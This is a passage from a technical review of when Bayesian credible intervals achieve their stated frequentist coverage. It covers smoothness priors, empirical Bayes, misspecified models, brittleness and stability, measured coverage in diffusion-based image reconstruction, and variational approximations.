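How smooth the prior may be depends on the summary. If the summary's coefficients $w_i$ shrink like $i^{-q-1/2}$, with $q \ge p$, the theorem requires $\alpha < \beta - \tfrac12 + q - p$. In the running example, with $\beta = p = 1$, the tent has $q = \tfrac32$, so any $\alpha$ below 1 is allowed. A smooth bell-shaped weight that vanishes near both ends has coefficients that shrink faster than any power of $i$, so even the prior with $\alpha = 5$ gives exact coverage in the limit. The same posterior can therefore give a calibrated interval for a smooth average of the curve even when its band for the curve itself is worthless. But getting close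 to the limit may take a very large sample, because the data first have to determine every coefficient that matters for the average. At $n = 10^8$, the $\alpha = 5$ prior still kept the data from determining the fourth coefficient.

### Learning the smoothness from the data

Estimating the whole function requires a prior of suitable smoothness, and Szabó and colleagues study the common practice of choosing the smoothness $\alpha$ from the data. For each $\alpha$, the model makes $Y_i$ normal with mean 0 and variance $\kappa_i^2 i^{-1-2\alpha} + 1/n$. In this method, called empirical Bayes, the analyst picks the $\hat\alpha$ between 0 and an upper limit $A$ that makes the observed data most probable, then computes the posterior as if $\hat\alpha$ had been fixed in advance. A fully Bayesian analyst would also put a prior on $\alpha$.

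Szabó and colleagues point out that no method, Bayesian or not, can produce a ball that has good coverage for truths of every smoothness and is also no larger than each truth requires.

Empirical Bayes fails when the coefficients that the data can inform make the true function look smoother than it is. For the Volterra operator, with a true function of smoothness $\beta = 1$ and $n = 10^{10}$, the data can inform roughly the first $n^{1/5} = 100$ coefficients. Suppose the coefficients from the 10th to the 100th are zero and later ones are not. The data then look as if they came from a very smooth function, so $\hat\alpha$ is too large and the credible ball is too small. Szabó and colleagues construct a single function with infinitely many such gaps, for which coverage tends to 0 along an increasingly sparse sequence of sample sizes, even if the radius is multiplied by a constant.

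Their remedy is to exclude such functions. A truth satisfies the polished-tail condition if, for some constants $L_0$, $N_0$ and $\rho \ge 2$,

$$\sum_{i \ge N} \mu_{0,i}^2 \;\le\; L_0 \sum_{i=N}^{\rho N} \mu_{0,i}^2 \qquad \text{for all } N \ge N_0.$$

The sum of squared coefficients beyond frequency $N$ must be at most a constant multiple of the sum over a block just beyond $N$. Coefficients that shrink like $i^{-3/2}$ satisfy this easily, because the block from $N$ to $2N$ holds about three quarters of the remaining sum. A function with ever longer gaps between its nonzero coefficients fails, because at the start of a long gap the block sum is zero while later coefficients still contribute to the remaining sum.

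For polished-tail truths, Szabó and colleagues prove that multiplying the radius of the 95% ball by some factor $L$ makes its coverage tend to 1. The convergence is uniform over all such truths with the same constants, and the enlarged radius still has the best possible order of magnitude. This is weaker than a guarantee for the 95% ball itself, because $L$ may have to exceed 1. The theory also gives no usable value for $L$. One bound in the paper is $(3\rho^{3(1+2p)})^A$, which equals $1{,}536^A$ for the Volterra operator with $\rho = 2$.

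How much the exclusion matters is debatable. In its favour, excluding these functions makes the estimation problem at most slightly easier, so they are not the main source of its difficulty. Every prior in the family also gives polished-tail functions probability 1, and Szabó and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes one of these priors has already accepted the condition. But someone who worries that the prior is wrong has not accepted that belief. No data set can show whether the true function meets the condition either, because the condition concerns coefficients that the data cannot determine, and an arbitrarily small change to the fine detail of any function can turn it into one that the method fails to cover.

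An analyst who is sure of a minimum smoothness and knows a bound on the size of the function can instead use confidence balls that adapt to any smoothness between that minimum and twice the minimum, without excluding gaps. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) extends the polished-tail approach to a more general class of models.

### Nonlinear forward operators

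All of these results rely on splitting the problem into separate coefficients, which a nonlinear forward operator usually prevents. In *Frequentist Coverage of Bayes Posteriors in Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors*, Baek and Papagiannouli replace the nonlinear operator by its best linear approximation near the truth and control the error. Their main example is Darcy flow, which describes how a fluid moves through rock or soil. The unknown is the conductivity $a$ at each point underground, and the data are noisy readings, at random places, of a field $u$ that solves

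$$-\nabla\cdot(a\nabla u) = f$$

for a known source $f$. Engineers use such models to predict how radioactive waste would spread from an underground repository.

The theorem concerns 95% intervals for a weighted average of the unknown function. If the bias is negligible relative to the posterior spread, coverage is at least 95% in the limit. It is exactly 95% if the weight function meets a condition like the one for linear problems, but with the operator replaced by its linear approximation. In Darcy flow, even infinitely smooth weights can fail this condition, so smoothness no longer guarantees exact coverage.

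The assumptions are substantial:

- The noise is Gaussian with known variance, and the forward operator is correct, bounded and differentiable, and does not amplify changes in the unknown without limit.
- The prior is Gaussian and gives enough probability to functions that would produce nearly the right data.
- The true function is smoother than typical draws from the prior. For the priors of the previous section, the requirement amounts to $\beta \ge \alpha + \tfrac12$, which is undersmoothing again.
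- The posterior already concentrates around the truth.
- Two functions that differ noticeably also differ noticeably in their (linearised) effects on the data.

The last assumption excludes severely ill-posed problems such as the heat equation, where a large fine-scale oscillation in the unknown can barely affect the data. For Darcy flow, Baek and Papagiannouli also assume that the conductivity is known near the boundary and has a known positive minimum. The scale of their prior depends on the smoothness of the true conductivity, so an analyst who does not know that smoothness is no better off than in the linear case.

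### When the likelihood is wrong

Every guarantee so far assumes the right likelihood. Kleijn and van der Vaart ask what happens when the data come from a distribution $p_0$ that the model $p_\theta$ cannot reproduce for any $\theta$. The posterior still narrows to a single value $\theta^*$, the one that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\int p_0(x)\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,dx.$$

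This divergence measures how poorly $p_\theta$ stands in for $p_0$, so $\theta^*$ is the best-fitting wrong parameter. Let $V$ be the second derivative of the divergence at $\theta^*$, and let $D$ be the variance, under the true distribution, of the derivative of $\log p_\theta(x)$ there. In large samples, then:

- the posterior is approximately normal with centre $\hat\theta_n$ and variance $\frac{1}{n}V^{-1}$;
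- over repeated experiments, $\hat\theta_n$ scatters around $\theta^*$ with variance $\frac{1}{n}V^{-1}DV^{-1}$.

The second expression is called the sandwich variance. It equals the first when the model is correct, because then $D = V$. The two generally differ when the model is wrong, and the interval then has the wrong width even as an interval for $\theta^*$. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that coverage can then be arbitrarily far from the nominal level. The interval can be too wide or too narrow, as *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) also finds for models in which the parameters of many groups share a common distribution.

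The simplest case is an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, with numbers added. An analyst estimates a mean from $n$ measurements and assumes that the noise has variance 1, but its true variance is 4. Here $V = 1$ and $D = 4$. The best-fitting value $\theta^*$ is the true mean, so the 95% interval converges on the right value. However, its half-width is $1.96/\sqrt n$, while the estimate has standard deviation $2/\sqrt n$. The interval contains the true mean when a standard normal variable lies within $\pm 0.98$, which happens 67% of the time. Since $n$ cancels, more data do not change this figure. If the true variance were 1/4, coverage would be 99.99%.

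Now let the noise variance really be 1, but suppose that the instrument adds a constant offset $b$ to every reading and the model leaves it out. Then $\theta^*$ is the true value plus $b$. The width is correct and the location is not, and coverage is

$$\Phi(1.96 - b\sqrt n) - \Phi(-1.96 - b\sqrt n),$$

which tends to 0 for any offset other than zero. The table sets these two errors beside a wrong prior, using direct measurements throughout. In the wrong-prior column the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 and the truth is 0.5; the other two columns use a flat prior.

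| $n$ | Wrong prior | Noise variance 4, assumed 1 | Offset of 0.2, left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 67% | 83% |
| 100 | 1% | 67% | 48% |
| 400 | 38% | 67% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 67% | 0% |

At $n = 25$ the offset looks like the least of the three problems, and at $n = 10{,}000$ it is the worst.

Even a model with correct parameter estimates can be wrong about other quantities. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) considers an analyst who fits a normal distribution to data that are not normal. The posterior recovers the true mean and standard deviation, but the fitted model can underestimate the probability of a value six or more standard deviations from the mean by a factor of about 14 million. In that extreme case, the data would soon reveal that they are not normal, but moderately heavy tails are harder to notice.

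### Model discrepancy

The offset is the simplest form of model discrepancy, which is the difference between a forward operator's predictions and the real system's behavior. Nearly all physical models have some discrepancy. The obvious fix is to treat it as another unknown, and the offset example shows how much that can achieve.

Suppose $b$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and $\theta$ still has a flat prior. The measurements provide information only about the sum $\theta + b$, so the posterior variance of $\theta$ is $1/n + 0.04$. At $n = 10{,}000$ the interval's half-width is 0.39, compared with 0.02 for an analyst who ignores the offset. The wider interval contains the truth almost every time if the real offset is 0.2, and almost never if it is 0.5. More data will not narrow it much further or show which case applies. The prior on the offset still matters at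 any sample size, because the Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies only when the data can distinguish the parameters.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014), found the same difficulty in a simple simulated system whose discrepancy was an unknown function. Ignoring the discrepancy gave biased and overconfident estimates. Modelling it flexibly gave good predictions within the range of the data, but recovering the physical parameter also required realistic prior information about the discrepancy. Similarly, a scientist can predict new readings from an instrument without knowing its offset, but needs a second instrument or some knowledge of the first to estimate the physical constant being measured.

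### Brittleness and stability

If every model is somewhat wrong, one would hope that small errors do only small damage. Theorems exist on both sides.

On the reassuring side, Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, credits Stuart with showing in 2010 that, for Gaussian priors and noise, the posterior changes only a little when the data or the numerical approximation of the forward operator change a little. Sprungk extends such results to changes in the prior. In total variation distance,

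$$d(\text{posterior}, \text{posterior}') \le \frac{2}{Z}\, d(\text{prior}, \text{prior}'),$$

where $Z$ is the average of the likelihood over the prior, with the likelihood scaled so that it never exceeds 1.

The constant $2/Z$ grows as the data become more informative. In the one-number example with a truth of 1.5 and a typical measurement, it is about 5.5 at $n = 100$, 770 at $n = 10{,}000$ and 9,000 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. The distance between two distributions is never more than 1, so at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ the bound is useful only for priors within about 0.0001 of each other.

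This does not contradict the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the prior matters less as data accumulate, because the theorem requires the prior to have positive density around the true value. Sprungk explains that a tiny change can remove the true value from the prior's support. In the example, removing the interval from 1.49 to 1.51 changes the prior by only 0.0002 in total variation. At $n = 10^8$ the original posterior has standard deviation 0.001 and lies almost entirely inside that interval. The altered posterior must lie outside it, so the distance between the two posteriors is nearly 1.

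Owhadi and colleagues use a similar gap to prove a more alarming result, which they call brittleness. In their example, an analyst wants the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and has one observation, at 0.5. The first model has a parameter $\theta$, uniform between 0 and 1, that shifts the bulk of the distribution from one end to the other. Its posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. The second model is the same, except that for every $\theta$ below 0.999 it divides the density by a billion in a very narrow gap around 0.5. Only values of $\theta$ above 0.999 can then readily explain the observation, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1. A mirror-image model gives nearly 0. The general theorem is that, for any number of observations, arbitrarily small changes to the model can move the posterior estimate to any value the original model class allows, provided the analyst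 records the observations precisely enough.

Both theorems hold because they use different measures of "small". Owhadi and colleagues call two priors close if each distribution in the first has a close counterpart in the second, and the narrow gap hardly alters any of the distributions. Sprungk's bound depends on how much probability the two priors place on the same distributions. By that measure the two models are almost as far apart as possible, since they share only the distributions with $\theta$ above 0.999, so the bound permits any change in the posterior. The same is true if one compares likelihoods, because the gap changes the log-likelihood at the observed value by about 21 for nearly every $\theta$, a large change in Sprungk's distance.

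One objection to the brittleness result is that nobody would choose a model with a gap exactly where the observation later fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a worst case over many priors always depends on the data, and that the instability is a by-product of learning. To show this, they limit how strongly the data can favour one candidate distribution over another. They estimate the probability of a value above 0.75, using a class of priors that allows estimates of up to 0.5. If every candidate gives the data the same probability, the posterior estimate cannot exceed 0.5 either, but nothing can be learned. If the probabilities may differ from a reference value by a factor of 2 in either direction, the upper limit on the posterior estimate rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it rises to 0.99. Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas*,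 add that the problem does not seem specific to Bayesian methods.

The objection is stronger when applied to coverage. Coverage averages over data sets, and an analyst who fixes a narrow gap in advance will rarely see an observation fall into it. With a few observations, the second model's intervals would therefore have nearly the same coverage as the first's. Brittleness shows that an analyst cannot use a given data set to establish that its analysis holds under every nearby model. This is a different problem from the one shown by the 67% and 0% in the table.

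Stability theorems give limited reassurance when the unknown is a function. Two Gaussian priors on a function can look almost identical and still not overlap at all. The priors with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.01$ are such a pair, so their total variation distance is 1 and the bound is uninformative. Sprungk also proves bounds in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move rather than how much of it overlaps. The two posteriors in the example with the missing interval are only about 0.01 apart in that distance. These bounds need further conditions, including a limit on how far apart two candidate functions can be. They also compare one analyst's posterior only with another's, and two analysts who leave out the same offset will agree closely on the same wrong interval.

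## Coverage measured in Bayesian image reconstruction

The smoothness theorems describe coverage in the limit of infinite data, but a hospital or observatory works with one instrument, a fixed amount of noise and whatever images it collects. To measure coverage in that situation, Thong and colleagues ran five Bayesian methods on real photographs, using about 1,100 GPU hours.

### A test on blurred photographs

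Their test repeats the same steps 2,500 times:

1. Pick a photograph at random from a test set.
2. Blur it and add noise, exactly as the method's likelihood assumes.
3. Sample from the method's posterior and build a region of images with a stated probability, such as 95%.
4. Check whether the original photograph lies inside the region.

The photographs are 96 × 96 pixels and show animals and vehicles. For three of the methods, the region is a ball around the posterior mean, large enough to hold 95% of the samples. For the total-variation and learned convex priors, the region consists of the images with the highest posterior density.

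The five methods differ mainly in their priors:

- The hierarchical Gaussian method favours smooth images and estimates the scale of its prior along with the image.
- The total-variation method penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and estimates the strength of the penalty from the data.
- The learned convex prior has about 5,000 parameters, which the authors fitted to patches of photographs.
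- The plug-and-play method never writes its prior down. It uses a network with about 560,000 parameters that removes noise from images. The change that the network makes to an image approximates the direction in which the prior probability rises, and the sampler follows that direction with random steps added.
- DDRM (Denoising Diffusion Restoration Model) uses a diffusion model with 280 million parameters, which generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually.

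| Method | Coverage at nominal 80% | At 95% | At 99% | Accuracy (dB) | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Gaussian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30.1 | 0.6 |
| Total variation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.7 | 1.0 |
| Learned convex prior | 91.2% | 92.7% | 94.1% | 32.0 | 5.3 |
| Plug-and-play denoiser | 89.6% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 33.0 | 5.1 |
| DDRM | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 43.0 | 13.5 |

Accuracy is measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which 10 extra decibels mean a squared error ten times smaller. DDRM was the most accurate method, with a squared error about a tenth of that of the next most accurate method, but its coverage was one of the two worst, and its 95% regions almost never contained the true photograph. The total-variation method was among the least accurate, yet its regions always contained the true photograph. The comparison of accuracy is a little loose,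 because the older methods worked on greyscale versions of the photographs.

Both failures that the theorems allow therefore occur on ordinary photographs with a correct likelihood. The hierarchical Gaussian method seems to have an oversmoothing prior, since it favours smooth images and is overconfident. But the experiment does not establish that the prior causes the overconfidence, which Thong and colleagues attribute to a model that its designers chose for fast computation.

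### Why the results are so extreme

For a whole image, a small error in the posterior is enough to reduce coverage to 0%, for the same reason that the theorems for balls gave limits of 0 and 1. Suppose that the posterior treats the 9,216 pixels of a greyscale photograph as independent and Gaussian, with the right centre. If the posterior standard deviation is 2% too small, the coverage of the 95% ball falls to 13%. If it is 5% too small, coverage is zero, and if it is 5% too large, coverage is 100%. The errors in real reconstructions are correlated between pixels, which weakens the effect, but the percentages in the table still indicate the direction of an error better than its size.

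The same effect casts doubt on the two methods that seem to do well. As the nominal level rises from 80% to 99.9%, the coverage of the learned convex prior rises only from 91.2% to 95.0%. The method is therefore conservative at low levels and overconfident at high ones, and its coverage matches the nominal level at around 92%. At a nominal 99.9%, one photograph in twenty lies outside the region, fifty times the stated one in a thousand. The regions for different levels are nearly the same size, so most photographs probably fall inside all of them and a minority fall outside all of them. The 92.7% would then be an average of images with far too much coverage and images with almost none. Thong and colleagues consider this kind of cancellation a minor problem as long as most methods are so far off even on average.

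### Wrong prior or faulty sampler

With the likelihood correct by design, these errors must come from the prior or the computation, and the test cannot separate the two.

Thong and colleagues drew only 100 samples per photograph from DDRM, against at least 20,000 from each of the other methods, and used the same 100 samples to find the centre of the ball and to set its radius. Such samples lie slightly closer to their own average than a new draw from the same posterior would, which lowers coverage. A rough calculation for a colour image with 27,648 independent Gaussian values gives even an exact posterior, sampled this way, coverage of only about 24% at a nominal 95%, and 48% at 99%. DDRM's figures were 0% and 0.9%, so the small number of samples may have lowered its coverage but does not explain how low it was.

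Testing the sampler in isolation requires a problem with a known prior and an exact posterior for comparison. Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025), in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, built such problems from one-dimensional signals of 64 points, where each signal is a running sum of random jumps. The distribution of the jumps is known, and Gibbs sampling, which is slow but exact, can draw from the true posterior. They also replaced the neural network inside each diffusion sampler with an essentially exact denoiser, so that errors could come only from how the sampler uses the measurements.

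Gibbs sampling had coverage between 86% and 92%, close to the nominal 90%. For four of the six jump distributions, across all four measurement types, the diffusion samplers C-DPS and DiffPIR had coverage of at most 15% and 1% respectively, and usually zero. A third diffusion sampler, DPnP, ranged from 6% to 67%. When jumps could be exactly zero, C-DPS and DiffPIR had 100% coverage. This is no better, because Zach and colleagues count the true signal as covered unless its posterior density is lower than that of about 90% of the samples, so a sampler that returned only very improbable signals would also have 100% coverage.

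For blurred signals with Gaussian jumps, the average of each sampler's output had a squared error only about 2% to 3% above the lowest possible, but coverage was 0% for two of the samplers and 12% for the third. Zach and colleagues had tuned the samplers for low squared error, which depends on the average of the samples and not on their spread.

The reason lies in a shortcut that most diffusion samplers take. At each step the sampler holds a partly cleaned image $x_t$ and needs to know how well it agrees with the measurement $y$. The correct answer is

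$$p(y \mid x_t) = \int p(y \mid x_0)\,p(x_0 \mid x_t)\,dx_0,$$

an average over every clean image $x_0$ that could lie beneath the remaining noise. Nobody can compute this average at every step, so samplers approximate it. C-DPS, for example, puts the mean of the possible clean images in place of all of them, as if there were no uncertainty left about $x_0$. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, compared such approximations with a version that becomes exact as the training set grows. The approximations made the posterior too narrow or too wide at intermediate steps. The finished samples could then give the wrong weight to competing reconstructions, or show features that the measurements contradict. Burns and Fridovich-Keil found such errors even with linear measurements and Gaussian noise, provided the prior had several peaks. The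 results of Zach and colleagues go further in one respect, since their samplers lost coverage under a Gaussian prior, which has only one.

The smoothness theorems assume an exact posterior, so they do not cover this kind of failure. A practitioner who adopts a better prior but keeps the same sampler may remain just as overconfident.

### Has the picture changed since 2024?

It has in part. Some newer tests find diffusion posteriors that are close to calibrated, although they set an easier task than whole photographs.

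The most favourable results come from particle physics. Raj and Esha (2026), in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors*, studied a detector that records energy on a grid of 24 × 64 cells. They treated an 8 × 8 block of cells as dead and reconstructed it. They drew 1,000 true images from a diffusion model and used the same model as the prior, so the prior was correct by construction and any miscalibration could only come from the sampler. For each image, they measured how far the true average energy in the block lay from the posterior mean, in posterior standard deviations. A calibrated method gives values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

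| Sampler | Mean | Standard deviation | Implied coverage at nominal 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDNM | 0.01 | 1.03 | 94% |
| RePaint | 0.01 | 1.09 | 93% |
| Gradient-guided | 0.11 | 1.21 | 89% |
| DDRM | −0.36 | 1.24 | 87% |

The last column assumes that the values follow a normal distribution. Direct counts of coverage showed the same pattern, with DDNM and RePaint close to nominal coverage and DDRM overconfident at every level. DDRM also had the narrowest posterior of the four. DDNM and DDRM took the same time per image, so better calibration took no extra time in this case.

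Much of DDRM's rise from 0% in 2024 to 87% here comes from the change in the quantity tested. The average energy in a block is a single number, so a posterior standard deviation that is 5% too small lowers its coverage only from 95% to 94%. The same error would reduce the coverage of a ball in 9,216 dimensions to zero. Raj and Esha also treated the measurements in the working cells as free of noise and ran every sampler for 8,000 steps, whereas Thong and colleagues ran DDRM for 100.

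Credible intervals can also be too wide when the prior is learned and the true signals are real data. *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone* (2026) applies a diffusion prior to power grid measurements and checks one interval per signal against the recorded states. The diffusion posterior was conservative under some conditions. A simpler Gaussian model was calibrated on average, but its posterior spread was the same every hour, so the spread could not be used to tell easy hours from hard ones.

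Tests of one signal or one pixel at a time can miss errors in how pixels vary together. Suppose a faint star is equally likely to appear in either of two neighbouring pixels. A posterior that places a star in each pixel independently with probability one half is calibrated for both pixels, yet half its images show no star or two stars. *The information content of optical intensity interferometry* (2026), which reconstructs the surfaces of stars with a diffusion method, makes the same point about misplaced structure and therefore adds TARP, a test of the whole image. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) explains that TARP draws a random reference image for each true image and builds the credible region around that reference instead of around the posterior mean. Only the correct posterior has the right coverage at every level for every way of placing the reference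 images, so TARP is stricter than the 2024 test, which a wrong posterior can pass if its errors cancel.

### The equivariant bootstrap

Thong and colleagues say the most accurate method they know of for quantifying uncertainty in images is the equivariant bootstrap, which is not Bayesian. They did not include it in their own deblurring test, and base this claim on earlier experiments in *Equivariant Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Inverse Problems* (Tachella and Pereyra, 2023). Pereyra is an author of both papers.

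An ordinary bootstrap treats the reconstruction $\hat x$ as the truth. It simulates new measurements of $\hat x$, reconstructs again, and takes the difference between the two reconstructions as an estimate of the error. In ill-posed problems this badly underestimates the error. Suppose half the pixels of an image are missing and a crude method fills them with black. Measuring the filled image and filling it again gives the same image apart from noise, so the estimated error reflects only the noise, however wrong the black pixels are.

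The equivariant version makes use of symmetry. A photograph that someone has shifted or slightly rotated is still a plausible photograph. Each round of the method therefore

1. applies a random shift or rotation $T$ to $\hat x$;
2. simulates a measurement of the transformed image $T\hat x$;
3. reconstructs from that measurement and undoes the transformation.

In the example, different parts of the picture now fall on the missing pixels, so the method hides details that it had previously measured. The difference between the new reconstruction and $\hat x$ shows how badly the method reconstructs unmeasured details. The spread of these differences over many rounds sets the radius of the confidence region.

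Tachella and Pereyra tested their method on handwritten digits, photographs with half their pixels missing, and CT scans from 40 angles. On the larger images, the method's coverage stayed close to nominal, while the diffusion methods were overconfident and the plug-and-play sampler's coverage was accurate at only one confidence level. Each sample took one run of the reconstruction network, compared with 100 for the diffusion methods. The method's accuracy on photographs was similar to DDRM's, at 32.5 dB compared with 32.3 dB.

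The method's performance depends heavily on the choice of transformation. In a deblurring experiment with a network that treats every position alike, shifts did no better than the ordinary bootstrap, because shifting the image also shifted the error. Rotations worked well because the blur had a direction. Tachella and Pereyra chose the size of the shifts and rotations using 16 images with known ground truth. The method also needs the correct forward operator and noise distribution. It produces no posterior, so it cannot support every calculation that a Bayesian analysis allows.

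### Correcting the regions afterwards

Another approach, conformal prediction, rescales the regions of an unreliable posterior until they contain the right share of held-out images. It guarantees coverage on average over new images that resemble the held-out ones. Ekmekci and Cetin (2025), in *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging*, applied it to a diffusion method that restores handwritten digits from 10% of their pixels. Without the correction, the regions were conservative. With 100 held-out images to set the threshold, coverage was almost exactly nominal. *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) uses posterior samples to bound a reconstruction's quality rather than to enclose the true image. For MRI scans with between a half and a sixteenth of the usual measurements, the 95% bounds held very close to 95% of the time.

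Held-out images with known truths are often unavailable, as they are for maps of dark matter. Aldridge, Liaudat and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Conformal Prediction with Equivariant Bootstrapping for Image Uncertainty Quantification*, reconstruct such maps from the distorted shapes of distant galaxies. They start from the equivariant bootstrap and correct its regions using a formula that estimates the squared error from the measurements alone. In a test on 1,000 simulated observations, the corrected regions' coverage was close to the nominal level, while the ordinary bootstrap's was almost zero. The formula can estimate only errors that affect the measurements, which include nearly all errors in dark matter maps but none of those in the missing pixels of a photograph.

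Thong and colleagues point out that correcting the regions does not improve the underlying model. Enlarging all of DDRM's balls by the same factor until 95% of them contained the truth would not change which photographs had the widest balls, whether or not those were the photographs that DDRM had reconstructed worst.

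## What variational approximation does to intervals

Variational inference saves computation by replacing the exact posterior with an approximation. The approximation can inherit the exact posterior's coverage error, add a new error, or offset part of the old one. Which happens depends largely on the family of distributions the analyst allows.

### The variational objective

For large models, nobody can compute $p(y)$, the denominator in Bayes' theorem. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, describe how to avoid it: search a simpler family for the member $q$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence to the posterior of the unknown $\theta$,

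$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid y)\big) = \int q(\theta)\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta \mid y)}\,d\theta.$$

The divergence also contains $p(y)$, but only as an added constant. Rearranging gives

$$\log p(y) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid y)\big) + \underbrace{\int q(\theta)\log p(y \mid \theta)\,d\theta - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}.$$

Statisticians call $p(y)$ the evidence. A divergence is never negative, so the last two terms together are a lower bound on $\log p(y)$. Since $\log p(y)$ does not depend on $q$, raising this bound lowers the divergence by the same amount, and a computer can do this without knowing $p(y)$. The first term of the bound favours values of $\theta$ that explain the data, and the second penalises departures from the prior.

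The divergence is not symmetric. It is an average over $q$, so the penalty is severe if $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but mild if $q$ misses places where the posterior has plenty. Averaging over the posterior would reverse this, but nobody can compute the posterior needed for that average.

### Two correlated parameters

The most common family, called mean-field, treats all parameters as independent. Suppose the posterior for two parameters is normal, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Its contours are long, thin ellipses along the diagonal. A mean-field normal distribution with equal variances has circular contours, and if its variances matched the posterior's, the circles would extend far beyond the narrow sides of the ellipses. At the point $(1.5, -1.5)$, for instance, its density would be about 270 million times that of the posterior. Such mismatches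 greatly increase the divergence, so the mean-field distribution that minimizes it has smaller variances than the posterior.

The exact size follows from the precision matrix $\Lambda$, the inverse of the posterior's covariance matrix. If $q$ has the right centre and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, the divergence is

$$\frac12\sum_i\big(\Lambda_{ii}v_i - \log v_i\big) + \text{constant},$$

which is smallest at $v_i = 1/\Lambda_{ii}$. For two parameters with unit variance and correlation $\rho$, this is $1-\rho^2$, or 0.19 when $\rho = 0.9$. It is the variance that each parameter would have if the other were known exactly. The 95% interval shrinks from $\pm 1.96$ to $\pm 0.85$ and holds about 61% of the true posterior's probability. If the prior and likelihood are correct, average coverage over truths drawn from the prior is therefore 61% too. At a correlation of 0.99 it would be 22%.

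Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that approximating a correlated normal posterior this way always understates the parameters' spread. *Frequentist Asymptotics of Variational Laplace* (2025) extends the conclusion to large samples from more general models, where the variational distribution still concentrates around the true parameter.

A different divergence can fix the problem only in part, according to *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024). The paper considers three measures of uncertainty: the variances, the diagonal entries of the precision matrix, and the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the overall volume of the distribution. If the parameters are correlated in the true distribution, an approximation that treats them as independent can match at most one of the three.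 In the example, the choices are as follows:

| What the fit gets right | Fitted variance | Posterior probability in the 95% interval | Determinant (true value 0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| Determinant | 0.44 | 80% | 0.19 |
| Precisions | 0.19 | 61% | 0.04 |

The usual divergence gives the bottom row, and the reversed divergence gives the top row. Even the top row is correct only for each parameter separately.

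### Predictions can have too much spread

A prediction usually combines several parameters, and the mean-field approximation understates the variance of some combinations and overstates that of others. In the example, the sum of the two parameters has true variance 3.8 and their difference has 0.2. The mean-field fit gives both a variance of 0.38. Its 95% interval for the sum contains only 46% of the posterior's probability, while its interval for the difference contains 99.3%.

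Suppose the parameters are the weights of a linear regression, which predicts $x_1\theta_1 + x_2\theta_2$ for an input $(x_1, x_2)$. The weights have a posterior correlation of 0.9 when the training inputs mostly resemble $(1,-1)$, because such data determine the difference between the weights but not their sum. The exact posterior variance of the prediction is then 19 times as large at the unfamiliar input $(1,1)$ as at the familiar input $(1,-1)$, whereas the mean-field variance is the same at both.

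Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that this pattern is general in Bayesian linear regression. If the mean-field fit understates predictive variance in some directions, it must overstate it in others, where the training data concentrate. For a test input drawn from the training distribution, the expected predictive variance is too large. With a flat prior, the errors would cancel on average over the training inputs. With an ordinary prior, the data supply only part of the posterior's precision, so the fit overstates the variance on average.

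Variational approximation can therefore raise or lower coverage. In *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025), exact 95% intervals have 95% coverage under the correct prior, while mean-field intervals have higher coverage in some settings and lower coverage in others.

### Inducing variables

Variational inference for whole functions often uses a family that errs in the opposite direction. In the regression setting, the analyst has $n$ noisy readings of a function and a Gaussian process prior, which is a Gaussian prior on functions like those in the smoothness theorems. The posterior has an exact formula, but the computation it requires grows like $n^3$.

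Nieman, Szabo and van Zanten (2022), in *Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression*, study a popular variational approximation due to Titsias. The analyst chooses $m$ summaries of the function, called inducing variables, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. These can be the function's values at $m$ points or its first $m$ coefficients in a suitable basis. The variational family allows any joint normal distribution for the inducing variables, including correlated ones. Given these variables, the rest of the function has the same distribution as under the prior.

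When the inducing variables are coefficients, the fit updates the first $m$ coefficients almost as the exact posterior would. Every later coefficient keeps its prior mean of zero and its full prior variance. Since data can only reduce the variance in this model, the approximation never understates the posterior variance of these later coefficients.

Whether the wider interval helps depends on the true coefficient. The prior with $\alpha = 1$ gives the fifth coefficient a variance of 0.008. Fitting this coefficient to $n = 1{,}000$ direct readings with noise variance 1 cuts its variance to a ninth of that, so the unfitted 95% interval, which is the prior's interval, is three times as wide as the fitted one. If the true coefficient lies one prior standard deviation from zero, the fitted interval covers it 95% of the time and the unfitted interval always does. If it lies three prior standard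 deviations from zero, the fitted interval covers it 84% of the time and the unfitted interval never does, because it ignores the data that could correct a wrong prior.

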